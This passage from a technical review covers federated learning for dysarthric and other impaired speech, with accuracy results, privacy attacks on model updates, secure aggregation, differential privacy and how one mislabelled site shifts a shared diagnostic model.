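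Simulation also makes development look easier than it would be. For each combination of features, model and training method, Kalabakov and colleagues tried 100 groups of settings, each with five-fold cross-validation and three random starting points, for a total of 1,500 training runs. That is routine on one computer, but in a real federation every run would need all the hospitals to take part, so developers would have to try fewer settings and would probably end up with a worse model.

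The same team inspected every audio file by hand and, where necessary, identified who was speaking when. In a working federation, each hospital would have to do this itself, to the same standard.

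## Speech recognition for impaired speakers: federated experiments

Ordinary speech recognisers often get most words wrong when the speaker has dysarthria, and training them on impaired speech helps a great deal. This training is harder to share between sites than that of a disease detector. A detector gives one answer per recording and can rely on what patients have in common, but a recogniser has to get each word right, so it must also handle how patients differ. It also needs a transcript of every recording, not just one diagnosis per person.

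### Why one model may not suit every speaker

Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, measured these differences without federated learning. They tested a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser, on eight speakers from TORGO, an English corpus of people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Before adaptation, the word error rate averaged 70.9%, ranging from 7% for the clearest speaker to 149% for the hardest to understand. Training on the other patients' recordings lowered the average to 49.3% but made the model slightly worse for the clearest speaker.

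Training on a speaker's own recordings worked much better, with an average error rate of 36.5%, but the resulting models worked poorly for other speakers. The model adapted to a woman with severe dysarthria had an error rate of 42% on her speech and 136% on the speech of a man whose dysarthria was similarly severe. Averaging the parameters of two such models could easily produce a model that works for neither speaker.

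Other patients' recordings are most useful to someone who has made few of their own. With 128 of a speaker's own recordings, a model already trained on other patients reached about the same error rate as ordinary Whisper did with 256. With all the speaker's recordings, the two starting points gave the same average error rate. Raja and colleagues emphasise a lower figure of 32.6%, but they got it by picking the best of seven starting models for each speaker, apparently using the test results.

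### Holding local models near the shared one

Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, tried to keep the sites' models from diverging. They started from HuBERT, a pre-trained speech network already adapted to transcribe English audiobooks. They trained it on UASpeech, in which 16 people with dysarthria read single words, and treated each speaker as a separate site with 0.7 to 1.5 hours of training audio. They also used the Pitt corpus of interviews that assess older people's cognition, dividing 244 participants at random among ten sites. In both experiments, sites made one pass through their data per round, for 100 rounds.

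Regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that each site tries to minimise during training. The simplest version penalises distance from the shared model:

$$L_i = L_{\text{transcription}} + \lambda \, \lVert W_i - \overline{W} \rVert^2$$

Here $W_i$ stands for the parameters at site $i$, $\overline{W}$ for those of the shared model from the previous round, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. A site can still change a parameter if this improves its transcripts enough. Because the distance is squared, the penalty is larger for one large change than for several small ones that add up to the same amount.

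The team also tried two penalties on what the model computes. One keeps the site's intermediate embeddings close to the average across all sites. The other passes those embeddings through the later layers of a frozen copy of the shared model and penalizes the site's model when its letter predictions differ from the copy's. Of the three penalties, this last one worked best alone, and combining all three worked slightly better.

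The table shows word error rates on UASpeech by speaker intelligibility. The row without adaptation comes from *Self-supervised ASR Models and Features For Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition* (2024), which tested the same version of HuBERT on the same recordings.

| Training | Very low | Low | Medium | High | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 95.8% | 81.3% | 56.7% | 19.2% | 58.7% |
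| FedAvg | 72.4% | 38.8% | 22.8% | 6.7% | 32.0% |
| FedAvg with all three penalties | 71.5% | 38.2% | 22.5% | 6.2% | 31.5% |
| Central | 64.0% | 34.9% | 21.4% | 6.1% | 28.9% |

Plain FedAvg achieves 89% of the improvement from central training, and the penalties raise this to 91%. The penalties close just under a fifth of the 3.2-point gap between FedAvg and central training. On the Pitt corpus, the error rate was 44.0% without adaptation, 25.8% with FedAvg, 25.2% with the penalties and 23.5% with central training, so the penalties closed about a quarter of the gap.

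Speakers whom a recogniser already serves worst lose the most from federated training. FedAvg was 8.4 points behind central training for the least intelligible speakers and 0.7 points behind for the most intelligible. The penalties recovered less than one point of the 8.4-point gap.

More frequent communication worked better than any penalty. When sites exchanged updates after every small batch of recordings, federated training came close to central training on both datasets, and the penalties no longer made a significant difference. Most of the gap between federated and central training therefore probably comes from the sites' models drifting apart between exchanges. However, the more frequent exchanges made training take nine times as long, even in a simulation on two graphics processors.

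These error rates come from a fairly easy task. The same 16 people speak in the UASpeech training and test data, which is reasonable for a recogniser meant to serve them but doesn't show how it would handle a new patient. Many of the test words also appear in the training data. *Self-supervised ASR Models and Features For Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition* reports that a centrally trained HuBERT model had an error rate of 13.3% on words from the training data and 50.1% on other words.

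Central training can also do better than 28.9%. *On-the-fly Routing for Zero-shot MoE Speaker Adaptation of Speech Foundation Models* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports 21.0% for a single HuBERT model and 16.4% for a combination of several systems. The training data included speed-altered copies of recordings and recordings of healthy speakers saying the test words, both of which Zhong and colleagues left out. Recordings of healthy volunteers are usually easier to share than those of patients, so a federation could probably get some of this benefit by first training on them at the server.

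### Grouping similar recordings

A federation can train several models, each for a group of similar recordings, instead of keeping every site's model close to a single shared one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Cluster-based Personalized Federated Learning Strategy* (2024), using ADReSS, a set of spoken picture descriptions by people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They assigned each recording to one of seven groups according to how often each letter and pause appeared in a rough automatic transcript. They grouped recordings rather than people because one person's speech can vary considerably from moment to moment. For example, one participant's fluent "I don't know" and drawn-out "okay" ended up in different groups.

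The groups lowered the error rate to about 30%, from about 34% with FedAvg. Central training on the sites' pooled recordings raised the starting model's error rate from 35.1% to 46.6%. Hsu and colleagues suggest that differences within the data caused this, but FedAvg improved the same model with the same recordings, so unsuitable settings for central training seem a likelier cause. The result is therefore weak evidence that federated training works better than pooling.

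Assigning each recording to a single group works badly for those that fall between two groups. In 2025, Yang, Tzeng and Lee, in *Personalized Federated Learning with Fuzzy Clustering for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, let recordings belong partly to several groups:

1. The server trains a starting model on its own data, then collects features of the sites' recordings, such as the proportion of time spent pausing.
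2. The server finds the centre of each group and calculates how strongly each recording belongs to it.
3. Each site trains one copy of the model per group. It uses every recording whose membership is above a threshold, and stronger members count for more.
4. For each group, the server averages the sites' copies, weighting each site by the total membership of its recordings.
5. To transcribe a new recording, the system blends the predictions of the group models according to the recording's membership.

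The membership of recording $i$ in group $j$ is

$$u_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{c} \left( d_{ij} / d_{il} \right)^{2/(m-1)}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance from the recording to the group's centre, $c$ is the number of groups, and $m$ controls how soft the grouping is. With two groups and $m = 2$, a recording twice as far from the second centre as from the first belongs 80% to the first group and 20% to the second.

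The team used only the patients' recordings from ADReSS and TORGO. They gave half the data to the server and spread the rest over five sites.

| Training | ADReSS | TORGO |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuned without federation | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| FedAvg | 40.5% | 26.3% |
| Best method with one group per recording | 38.9% | 23.3% |
| Fuzzy groups | 34.1% | 21.6% |

Compared with no adaptation, FedAvg removed 41% of the errors on ADReSS and 67% on TORGO, while fuzzy groups removed 50% and 73%. Fuzzy groups made about 12% and 7% fewer errors than the best single-group method. The paper gives these relative reductions as 4.82% and 1.74%, which are actually the differences in percentage points. Fuzzy groups stayed ahead on both datasets at all nine membership thresholds tested.

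The study can't show how much of the gap to central training this closes, because no model in the table seems to have been trained on all the recordings in one place. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned only from the server's half of the data, as Hsu and colleagues' corresponding model did. The design also assumes that the server is allowed to hold half the patients' recordings, which is a lot to ask of hospitals that joined a federation to avoid sharing them.

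Fuzzy groups also increase the amount of data that sites send. The underlying network has 313 million parameters, so one copy takes about 1.25 gigabytes at standard precision. With four groups, each site would send around 5 gigabytes per round. Each site also sends the features used for grouping, which are health speech data.

### Personalising the upper layers

Personalised federated learning can also share some layers of a network and let others differ between speakers. *Decoupled Federated Learning for ASR with Non-IID Data* (2022) used this approach in speech recognition and reported lower error rates than with FedAvg. Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, applied it to dysarthria, using HuBERT and the same 16 UASpeech sites as their earlier study.

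HuBERT has 24 main layers. In the best version, the first six were the same for everyone, and the other 18 and the output layer differed between speakers. In each round, the sites first trained the lower layers, which the server averaged as in FedAvg. The sites then froze the lower layers, trained the upper ones and sent those to the server as well. For each speaker $i$, the server calculated a different average of everyone's upper layers:

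$$\overline{w}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( (1-\beta)\,\frac{n_j}{n} + \beta\, S_{ij} \right) w_j$$

The first term in the brackets is the usual weight, based on the amount of data. $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between speakers $i$ and $j$, scaled so that each speaker's similarities add to 1. The server calculates it from the sites' parameters, average embeddings of their recordings, or both. The setting $\beta$ controls how much similarity counts, and 0.8 worked best on UASpeech.

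Sites share all the trained layers, and the resulting models are less personal than the name suggests. The scaling makes the similarity weights fairly even. If a speaker had a raw similarity of zero to all 15 others, and all sites were the same size, her own upper layers would receive about 14% of the weight, compared with 6% under a plain average.

On UASpeech, combining both kinds of similarity lowered the error rate to 30.4%, from 31.5% with the three penalties. This closed 40% of the remaining gap to central training and brought the total improvement over no adaptation to 95% of what central training achieves. The least intelligible speakers gained most, as their error rate fell from 71.5% to 69.0%, but a recogniser that gets more than two words in three wrong is hardly usable. There was no gain for the most intelligible speakers.

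On TORGO, personalisation lowered the error rate of federated training from 11.8% to 11.3%, closing just under a quarter of the gap to central training (9.4%). (Yang and colleagues report higher error rates on TORGO, but they used another network and divided the data differently.) Central models can be personalised too. When Zhong and colleagues added small speaker-specific layers to them, the error rates fell to 27.7% on UASpeech and 8.8% on TORGO. The personalised federated models trail these models by about as much as the original federated models trailed the original central ones.

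Neither of the team's two studies reports how well local training works for each speaker, though training on a speaker's own recordings can be very effective. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), 1.4 hours of adaptation data reduced the error rate of a large Whisper model on read speech from 128.4% to 15.8%. Several UASpeech speakers have nearly that much data. But the ADReSS speakers had far less, and when Hsu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of them, the error rate rose from 35.1% to 39.7%. Federated training may therefore be most worthwhile for patients who can record only a few minutes of speech.

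### What personalisation implies for corrupted data

None of these experiments included a corrupted site, so their implications for data poisoning can only be inferred. If one site trains on wrong transcripts and every site keeps its upper layers private, the bad transcripts can affect other sites only through the shared lower layers. Each honest site can partly correct for this when it trains its own upper layers. Some evidence for this comes from image studies, cited in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), in which private final layers partly shielded honest sites from a backdoor.

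The method of Zhong and colleagues should give less protection, because the server mixes everyone's upper layers. An attacker could also try to resemble a chosen victim. If the attacker were perfectly similar to the victim and the other speakers had zero similarity, the formula would give the attacker about 12% of the weight in the victim's upper layers, twice the share in a plain average of 16 equal sites. Private layers can't help a site whose own transcripts are wrong, because they learn from the same mistakes.

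Grouping could increase the damage within a group while protecting everyone outside it. If only two of five sites have recordings in a group, in equal amounts, and one of them is corrupted, it determines half of that group's model, compared with a fifth in a plain average of five equal sites. Groups can get small quickly. When Yang and colleagues went from two groups to nine, the number of usable recordings per group fell by about 80%.

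Regularisation offers little protection against poisoning, because the penalty pulls honest sites towards the shared model even when that model is corrupted, and an attacker can leave the penalty out.

Differences between honest sites' data may help an attacker. In experiments on benchmark datasets, *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) found that attackers needed to control fewer sites when honest sites' data varied more. Honest updates then point in many directions, while the attackers' updates all point the same way. Attackers who controlled 0.5% of sites planted a backdoor that worked more than 70% of the time at 15% of the honest sites, despite defences. Speakers with dysarthria differ a great deal, so a federation of such speakers might be similarly vulnerable, though this is an inference and not a test result.

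## What model updates reveal about the speaker

The server has copies of the model from before and after a site trains on its recordings, and the difference between them depends on those recordings. Researchers have used this difference to guess speakers' accents, ages and speech disorders, to recognise the same person in two updates, and to rebuild short pieces of speech. Most of these attacks worked on updates from a single speaker, a setting closer to a federation of phones than to a federation of hospitals.

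### Inferring traits from one utterance

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour et al., 2025) tested whether a server could infer a speaker's personal traits from updates to a speech recogniser. The attacker runs the server and follows the normal training procedure. They have the shared model and a copy trained on one utterance by one speaker, but no audio, transcript or details about that speaker.

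To interpret the copy, the attacker trains the shared model separately on public recordings of people with known traits. This produces two groups of comparison models, for example from speakers with and without dysarthria. The attacker summarises each block of parameters by its mean, spread, minimum and maximum, which reduces the 244 million parameters of a small Whisper model to 1,916 numbers. The attacker then guesses that the speaker belongs to the group whose average is closer to the copy. The table shows how often the guess was right.

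| Trait | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria or none | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |

The dysarthria figures come from ten utterances by each of only 15 TORGO speakers, eight of whom have dysarthria. Always guessing "dysarthria" would be right 53% of the time, so the result for wav2vec 2.0 is close to chance. Whisper's 81% corresponds to about 12 of the 15 speakers, and with so few speakers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. Unlike in the other tests, the speakers also said different things, and the attack may have picked up some of those differences. The study is good evidence that an update can leak dysarthria,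 but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

The perfect score for age is surprising because the two groups were only 11 years apart at their closest, and telling them apart every time would be hard even with the audio. The same method did poorly on gender, which is much easier to hear. The attack may have partly detected something other than the voice, such as differences in recording equipment, though the study did not test this.

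### Why unfamiliar speech leaks more

Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. A speech recogniser trained on audiobooks has already been trained on many male and female voices, so the update reveals little about a new speaker's gender. An unfamiliar accent causes more errors, and these tend to be similar for people who share the accent, so their updates are similar too.

Al-Ali and colleagues tested this explanation on ten accents. At first, the attack on wav2vec 2.0 was at least 90% accurate for each accent. The team then trained the shared model on 137 recordings of other people with the same accents, before any speaker sent an update. Accuracy fell to 20% or less for every accent, compared with about 10% for guessing. For five accents not included in this extra training, the attack still identified between 79% and 100% of speakers.

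The same approach might hide dysarthria, since most recognisers learn mainly from healthy speech. The study did not test this, and a federation would first need recordings of impaired speech that it could use centrally. Unfamiliarity also can't explain all the results. Whisper leaked the most about dysarthria and emotion, even though it learned from 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, compared with 960 hours of labelled English for the other two models.

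Gender can leak too. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) had earlier inferred it from updates to emotion recognition models, with success rates from 70% to 97% across three datasets and six types of speech features. These models were small networks trained from scratch, and each update could draw on many utterances. Either difference might explain why gender leaked so much more than in the later study.

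Almost all of this leakage came from the first layer of the network. Updates sent after every small batch of recordings usually leaked somewhat more than updates sent after a full pass through a site's data. This creates a trade-off for speakers with dysarthria, because federated speech recognition came closest to central training when updates were exchanged after every batch.

### Recognising the speaker and rebuilding the speech

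An update can also work like a voiceprint. In *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models*, Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021) trained copies of a shared speech recogniser, each on about four minutes of one speaker's TED talks. They then ran the copies on half an hour of unrelated speech and compared how far each copy's internal outputs had moved from those of the shared model. This let them match copies from the same speaker with an equal error rate of 1–2%, meaning they wrongly matched 1–2% of pairs from different speakers and missed the same share of pairs from the same speaker.

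*Federated Learning for ASR based on Wav2vec 2.0* (Nguyen, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar attack during simulated federated training, using about five minutes of known speech from each target speaker. The equal error rate ranged from 5% to 20% in the more revealing layers and generally rose in later rounds, as the attack became less accurate. Speakers who join at the start therefore seem more exposed than those who join once the model has improved.

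At an error rate of 5%, searching 1,000 updates for one person would produce about 50 false matches and, most likely, the right one. That shortlist could be enough to identify the person if the attacker also knows their clinic or age. *VoxGuard* (2025) argues that average error rates are the wrong measure because even a few reliable identifications can violate privacy. Inferred traits could shorten the list further, even when some are wrong. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026), which matched speakers by profiles of their traits, found that consistent mistakes can help an attacker, because software that misjudges a voice in the same way twice still produces matching profiles.

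Rebuilding the speech itself is harder. The attacker starts with random input and adjusts it until it would produce the same update as the real recording. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) recovered detailed images this way. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2023) applied the idea to 400 one-second voice commands, with one command per update. When the model used mel spectrograms, a speaker recogniser accepted 90.5% of the rebuilt clips as the original speaker. With MFCCs, it accepted 2.5%. The paper suggests that the MFCCs' widely varying values made the search harder, so a better search might still succeed.

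Li and colleagues also point out that an attacker can calculate a training example's label directly from such an update. In a disease detector the label is the diagnosis, so a phone that sent an update from one recording could reveal whether its owner was a patient, even if the speech could not be recovered.

The evidence from a clinical dataset is thin. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024), in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, rebuilt one recording, from a healthy 26-year-old man, using a small network early in training. They describe the waveform as almost perfectly reconstructed, but it scored only 1.73 on a speech quality scale with a maximum of 4.5, and elsewhere they call it partly intelligible.

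### From one speaker to a hospital

A hospital's update usually combines recordings from many patients over many training steps. Identifying one patient from such an update would probably be much harder than recognising a speaker whose recordings alone trained a copy of the model, and the speech studies did not attempt it. Inferring that a neurology clinic has patients with dysarthria would reveal nothing new. The measured risks therefore apply most directly to training on patients' phones and to speech recognition experiments that treat each speaker as a site.

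Mixing recordings doesn't guarantee privacy. Geiping and colleagues found that averaging over several images or several training steps did not protect the images. A hospital that has few patients or sends updates after small batches might be vulnerable too. If the hospital trains only a small network on speech embeddings, as in the three-language Parkinson's study, an attacker would recover embeddings before any sound, but embeddings also help identify people.

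All these attackers were passive, but a malicious server could send sites an altered model designed to make their updates more revealing. *TIGER* (2026), a study of text models, notes that such attacks can extract substantially more information, although sites may detect them if they can inspect the model. The speech results therefore don't show the most that a dishonest server could learn.

### Secure aggregation

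Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the sites' updates. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send the values 4, 7 and 2 for one parameter. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 35. All calculations keep only the last two digits, so 99 + 1 gives 0.

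| Hospital | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50 +35 | 92 |
| C | 2 | −20 −35 | 47 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 213, which becomes 13 |

The server learns the total, 13, but each value it received looks random. A real system does this for every parameter, with a much larger counter. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), for example, uses a counter that wraps around at about 4.3 billion. Model parameters are not whole numbers, so sites must first scale and round them.

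If hospital C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks remain in the other two values. To prepare for this, each site splits its secret key into pieces and gives them to the others, which can together help the server remove the leftover masks. But if C's message was only late, the server could unmask C's update when it arrived. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves this by adding a second, private mask to every update. The other sites will help remove one kind of mask or the other for a given site, but never both.

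The masks cancel exactly, so secure aggregation reduces accuracy only through rounding. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the standard protocol less than doubles the amount of data sent and works even if a third of the devices drop out. *DisAgg* (2026) notes that the pairwise arrangement scales poorly, because every site must share a mask with every other. That matters for thousands of phones but much less for ten hospitals.

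Secure aggregation rules out some useful methods because the server can no longer compare the sites' updates. For instance, the personalised recogniser of Zhong and colleagues gives each speaker a different average based on how similar the sites' models are, which the basic protocol doesn't support. Hiding individual updates also makes corrupted ones harder to find.

Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the hospitals' updates can leak information, especially in a small federation. If there are only two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. If there are three, two can work together to get the third's. Secure aggregation also doesn't prevent the finished model from revealing information about the people whose data it was trained on.

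### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one person. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in that person's data, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ (delta) allows a small exception to the limit.

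Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's recordings were in the training data. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 1, seeing the model can raise that to at most 73%. If $\varepsilon$ is 7.5, the limit is above 99.9%. Researchers often describe $\varepsilon$ below 10 as strong privacy. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the worst case, but the evidence for this comes from testing attacks, not from the formula.

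Training meets this limit in two steps. First, the software clips each contribution, shrinking any that exceeds a maximum length. If the maximum is 1.5 and one patient's recordings would produce a model change of length 6, the software scales that change down to a quarter of its length. Second, it adds random noise in proportion to the maximum, large enough to hide whether any one contribution was present. Each further round reveals a little more, so the software also keeps a running total of the privacy loss.

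The protection depends on what counts as one contribution. A guarantee that covers one recording is weaker than one that covers all 50 of a patient's recordings, and protecting a whole hospital's data requires much more noise. The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server does, the hospitals must trust it with their original updates. Behnia, Birrell and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage*, have each site add noise before sending its update. They prove that their guarantee, which covers one training example at a time, holds even if the server misbehaves. However, the combined update usually contains more noise than if the server added it, because every site must add enough to protect itself.

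### What the noise costs in accuracy

In the largest clinical test, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues centrally trained a model on 1,979 German speakers to recognise dysarthria, two other conditions and healthy speech. Differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 7.51$) lowered its accuracy on new speakers from 99.1% to 95.3%, so it made about five times as many errors.

The task may also have been unusually easy. Nearly all the healthy speakers in the training data were under 30, while more than 90% of those with dysarthria were at least 30. A model could therefore separate these two groups largely by age, and the noise might obscure that simple difference less than it would obscure subtle signs of disease. The study's $\delta$ of 0.001 is also large for a dataset this size. A procedure that published each speaker's data with a one-in-a-thousand chance could satisfy it, while exposing about two of the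 1,979 speakers on average.

The loss was greater with less data. On the 100 Spanish speakers of PC-GITA, accuracy in detecting Parkinson's fell from 81.75% to 69.47% at an $\varepsilon$ of 7.42. When the model was first pre-trained on 360 hours of healthy English speech, accuracy was 78.75% at an $\varepsilon$ of 4.39. The test group had only 20 people, so each person accounted for five percentage points, and the apparent benefit of pre-training equals about two people. The study also reports the same non-private accuracy in both comparisons, so it doesn't show whether pre-training would have helped a non-private model too.

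Noise reduced accuracy more for some patients than for others. In the German data, accuracy in detecting dysarthria among people aged 30 to 49 fell from 99.5% without differential privacy to 92.9% at an $\varepsilon$ of 7.51 and 72.7% at 0.87. Among people aged 70 and over, it fell from 99.3% to 95.1% and 82.8%. Some of these groups are small, but a hospital that checked only overall accuracy could miss the difference.

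Feng and colleagues tested differential privacy in the federated training of a model that recognises emotion. When the attacker saw only one update, even an $\varepsilon$ of 1,000 greatly reduced the leakage of gender, but emotion recognition became one to five points worse. An attacker who combined updates from several rounds could infer gender again. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 or less stopped this attack too, but made emotion recognition substantially worse.

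Very large federations can lose less accuracy, because the noise needed to hide one person matters less when the server averages updates from many people. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on volunteers' English speech, treating each speaker as a site and protecting all of that person's recordings together. Clipping each layer separately limited the loss of accuracy. Noise raised the word error rate from 19.1% to 20.4%, and a larger amount raised it to 23.7%.

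Those figures correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of 7.2 with about 70 million users and 4.5 with about 7 million. The experiment itself had only 34,753 speakers, which put $\varepsilon$ in the millions and made the guarantee meaningless. Pelikan and colleagues assumed that the recogniser would perform equally well with the larger population, which they did not have the resources to simulate.

A federation of ten hospitals can't get this benefit by treating each hospital as one user. It can instead protect individual patients if every hospital clips and adds noise during its own training, but the loss of accuracy then depends on how many patients each hospital has. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) simulated Alzheimer's diagnosis across three sites, using no speech data, and found that adding a fixed amount of noise at each site made training unstable and clearly lowered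 accuracy. Adjusting the noise during training recovered five to seven percentage points.

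## How one poisoned site changes the shared model

Updates can carry errors between hospitals as well as information about patients. If a hospital trains on wrong labels, its update reflects them, and the server averages that update into the shared model. The harm depends on the hospital's weight in the average, which labels are wrong, and whether other hospitals have similar recordings with correct labels.

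### Who could corrupt a site, and why

Casaletto and colleagues advise health-data federations to assume that some member is a potential threat. This could be a dishonest insider, such as a data manager who can change diagnoses in the training files or an engineer who can also change the model update. An outsider who breaks into a hospital's systems can do whatever the stolen account allows, which might be limited to patient records. People who submit false recordings through an app can corrupt only their own data. Honest errors can also corrupt the data, as when a neurologist misses early Parkinson's or a faulty microphone adds a hum to every recording. In genetics, Casaletto and colleagues say, studies with too few people of non-European descent have arguably, if unintentionally, poisoned models against those people.

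Attackers also differ in what they want. Some would make the model worse for everyone, perhaps to harm a competitor. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time, because an operator whose model is 80% accurate has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%. Others would make the model fail for particular people, for instance by missing Parkinson's in women. Someone who wants a chosen result on demand, such as a person trying to pass a medical check, would use a backdoor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division into untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks.

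Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker realistic. One corrupts the data once, before training, and never sees the model being trained. The other controls the training software, sees the shared model and adapts the update to it. They dismiss an attacker who sees the model but alters only data, since anyone with that much access could alter the update instead. This reasoning makes sense for phones, where seeing the model means breaking into the device. It fits hospitals less well, because a hospital might be allowed to inspect the shared model but be unable to alter the software that sends updates.

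They also think altered updates are unlikely among hospitals, which are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. This is a reasonable argument about outsiders, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes, because well-maintained software will still train on a wrong diagnosis.

### The weight of one site

If a site has weight $w$ in the average and sends parameters that differ by $\Delta$ from those it would have sent honestly, the shared model after that round differs by $w\Delta$ from what it would have been.

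In the Parkinson's study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, weighting sites by their number of speakers would give the German site 46.8% of the weight and the Spanish and Czech sites 26.6% each. Equal weighting gives each site a third, which reduces the damage from a corrupted German site but increases the damage from a corrupted Spanish or Czech site.

A misreported count could greatly change the speaker-based weights. If the Czech hospital typed an extra zero and reported 1,000 speakers instead of 100, its weight would rise from 26.6% to 78.4%.

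These weights are far larger than those in a federation of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of phones, or the updates from at most 0.01%. They criticise earlier studies for assuming that attackers control 25% of participants, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. Each of these three hospitals has more than 25% of the total weight under either weighting, so a single bad site would exceed that level.

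### Patients relabelled as healthy

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to calculate when all the errors go in one direction. Let $p$ be the true probability that a speaker with a given recording has Parkinson's. Suppose that a share $a$ of the training data comes from a site that has labelled every patient healthy, and that the sites' data are otherwise identical. Among recordings like this one, the corrupted site contributes a share $a$, none of them labelled "patient". The honest sites contribute the remaining $1-a$, of which a share $p$ are labelled "patient". The model therefore learns

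$$q = a \cdot 0 + (1-a)\,p = (1-a)\,p.$$

If the model flags speakers whose learned probability is above one half, it now flags only those with

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-a)}.$$

When $a$ is a third, the cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A speaker with a 70% chance of having Parkinson's gets a score of 0.47, so the model does not flag them. When $a$ reaches one half, the model flags nobody.

The same formula appears in *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026), where the wrong labels belong to frauds that auditors never found. Statisticians call this one-sided label noise, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018).

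The number of missed patients depends on both the cut-off and how $p$ varies between speakers. The table below assumes $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of $c$, sensitivity is $1-c^2$ and specificity is $2c-c^2$. Without corruption, this gives an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.83, which is close to what the Parkinson's study found.

| Site that relabels its patients | Weight | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
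|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Spanish or Czech, weighted by speakers | 26.6% | 0.68 | 53.6% | 89.8% | 71.7% |
| Any one site, weighted equally | 33.3% | 0.75 | 43.8% | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| German, weighted by speakers | 46.8% | 0.94 | 11.6% | 99.6% | 55.6% |

If the Czech site relabelled its patients and the server weighted each site by its number of speakers, accuracy would fall by about three points, which is well within the margin of error for a test on 100 people. But sensitivity would fall by 21 points, so a hospital that checked sensitivity against reliable diagnoses would probably notice a problem.

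It might not recognise the cause, though, because ordinary differences between sites can produce the same pattern as poisoning. In the actual study, the federated model had a sensitivity of 62.0% and a specificity of 90.8% on Czech speakers, much like the second row of the table, although nobody had relabelled any data.

The AUC stays at 0.83 in every row because multiplying every probability by the same number doesn't change the ranking. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this proportionality a very useful property. It means a hospital with enough correctly labelled recordings could undo the damage by lowering its threshold to $(1-a)/2$, or one third when $a$ is a third. It wouldn't need to know $a$, since it could choose the threshold that works best on its own patients.

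Relabelling healthy people as patients has the opposite effect. With a third of the data corrupted this way, the cut-off falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and false alarms increase.

The formula also suggests that small numbers of accidental labelling errors do little harm. If one of three equally weighted hospitals missed one in ten of its Parkinson's cases at random, $a$ would effectively be 3.3% and the cut-off would be 0.52. One false label among the 188 patients in the three corpora would move the cut-off to about 0.503.

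### Random errors in both directions

Labels can also be wrong in both directions, for example because someone misaligned two columns of a spreadsheet. Suppose every label, whether "patient" or "healthy", has the same chance $a$ of being flipped. The model then learns

$$q = (1-a)\,p + a\,(1-p) = (1-2a)\,p + a.$$

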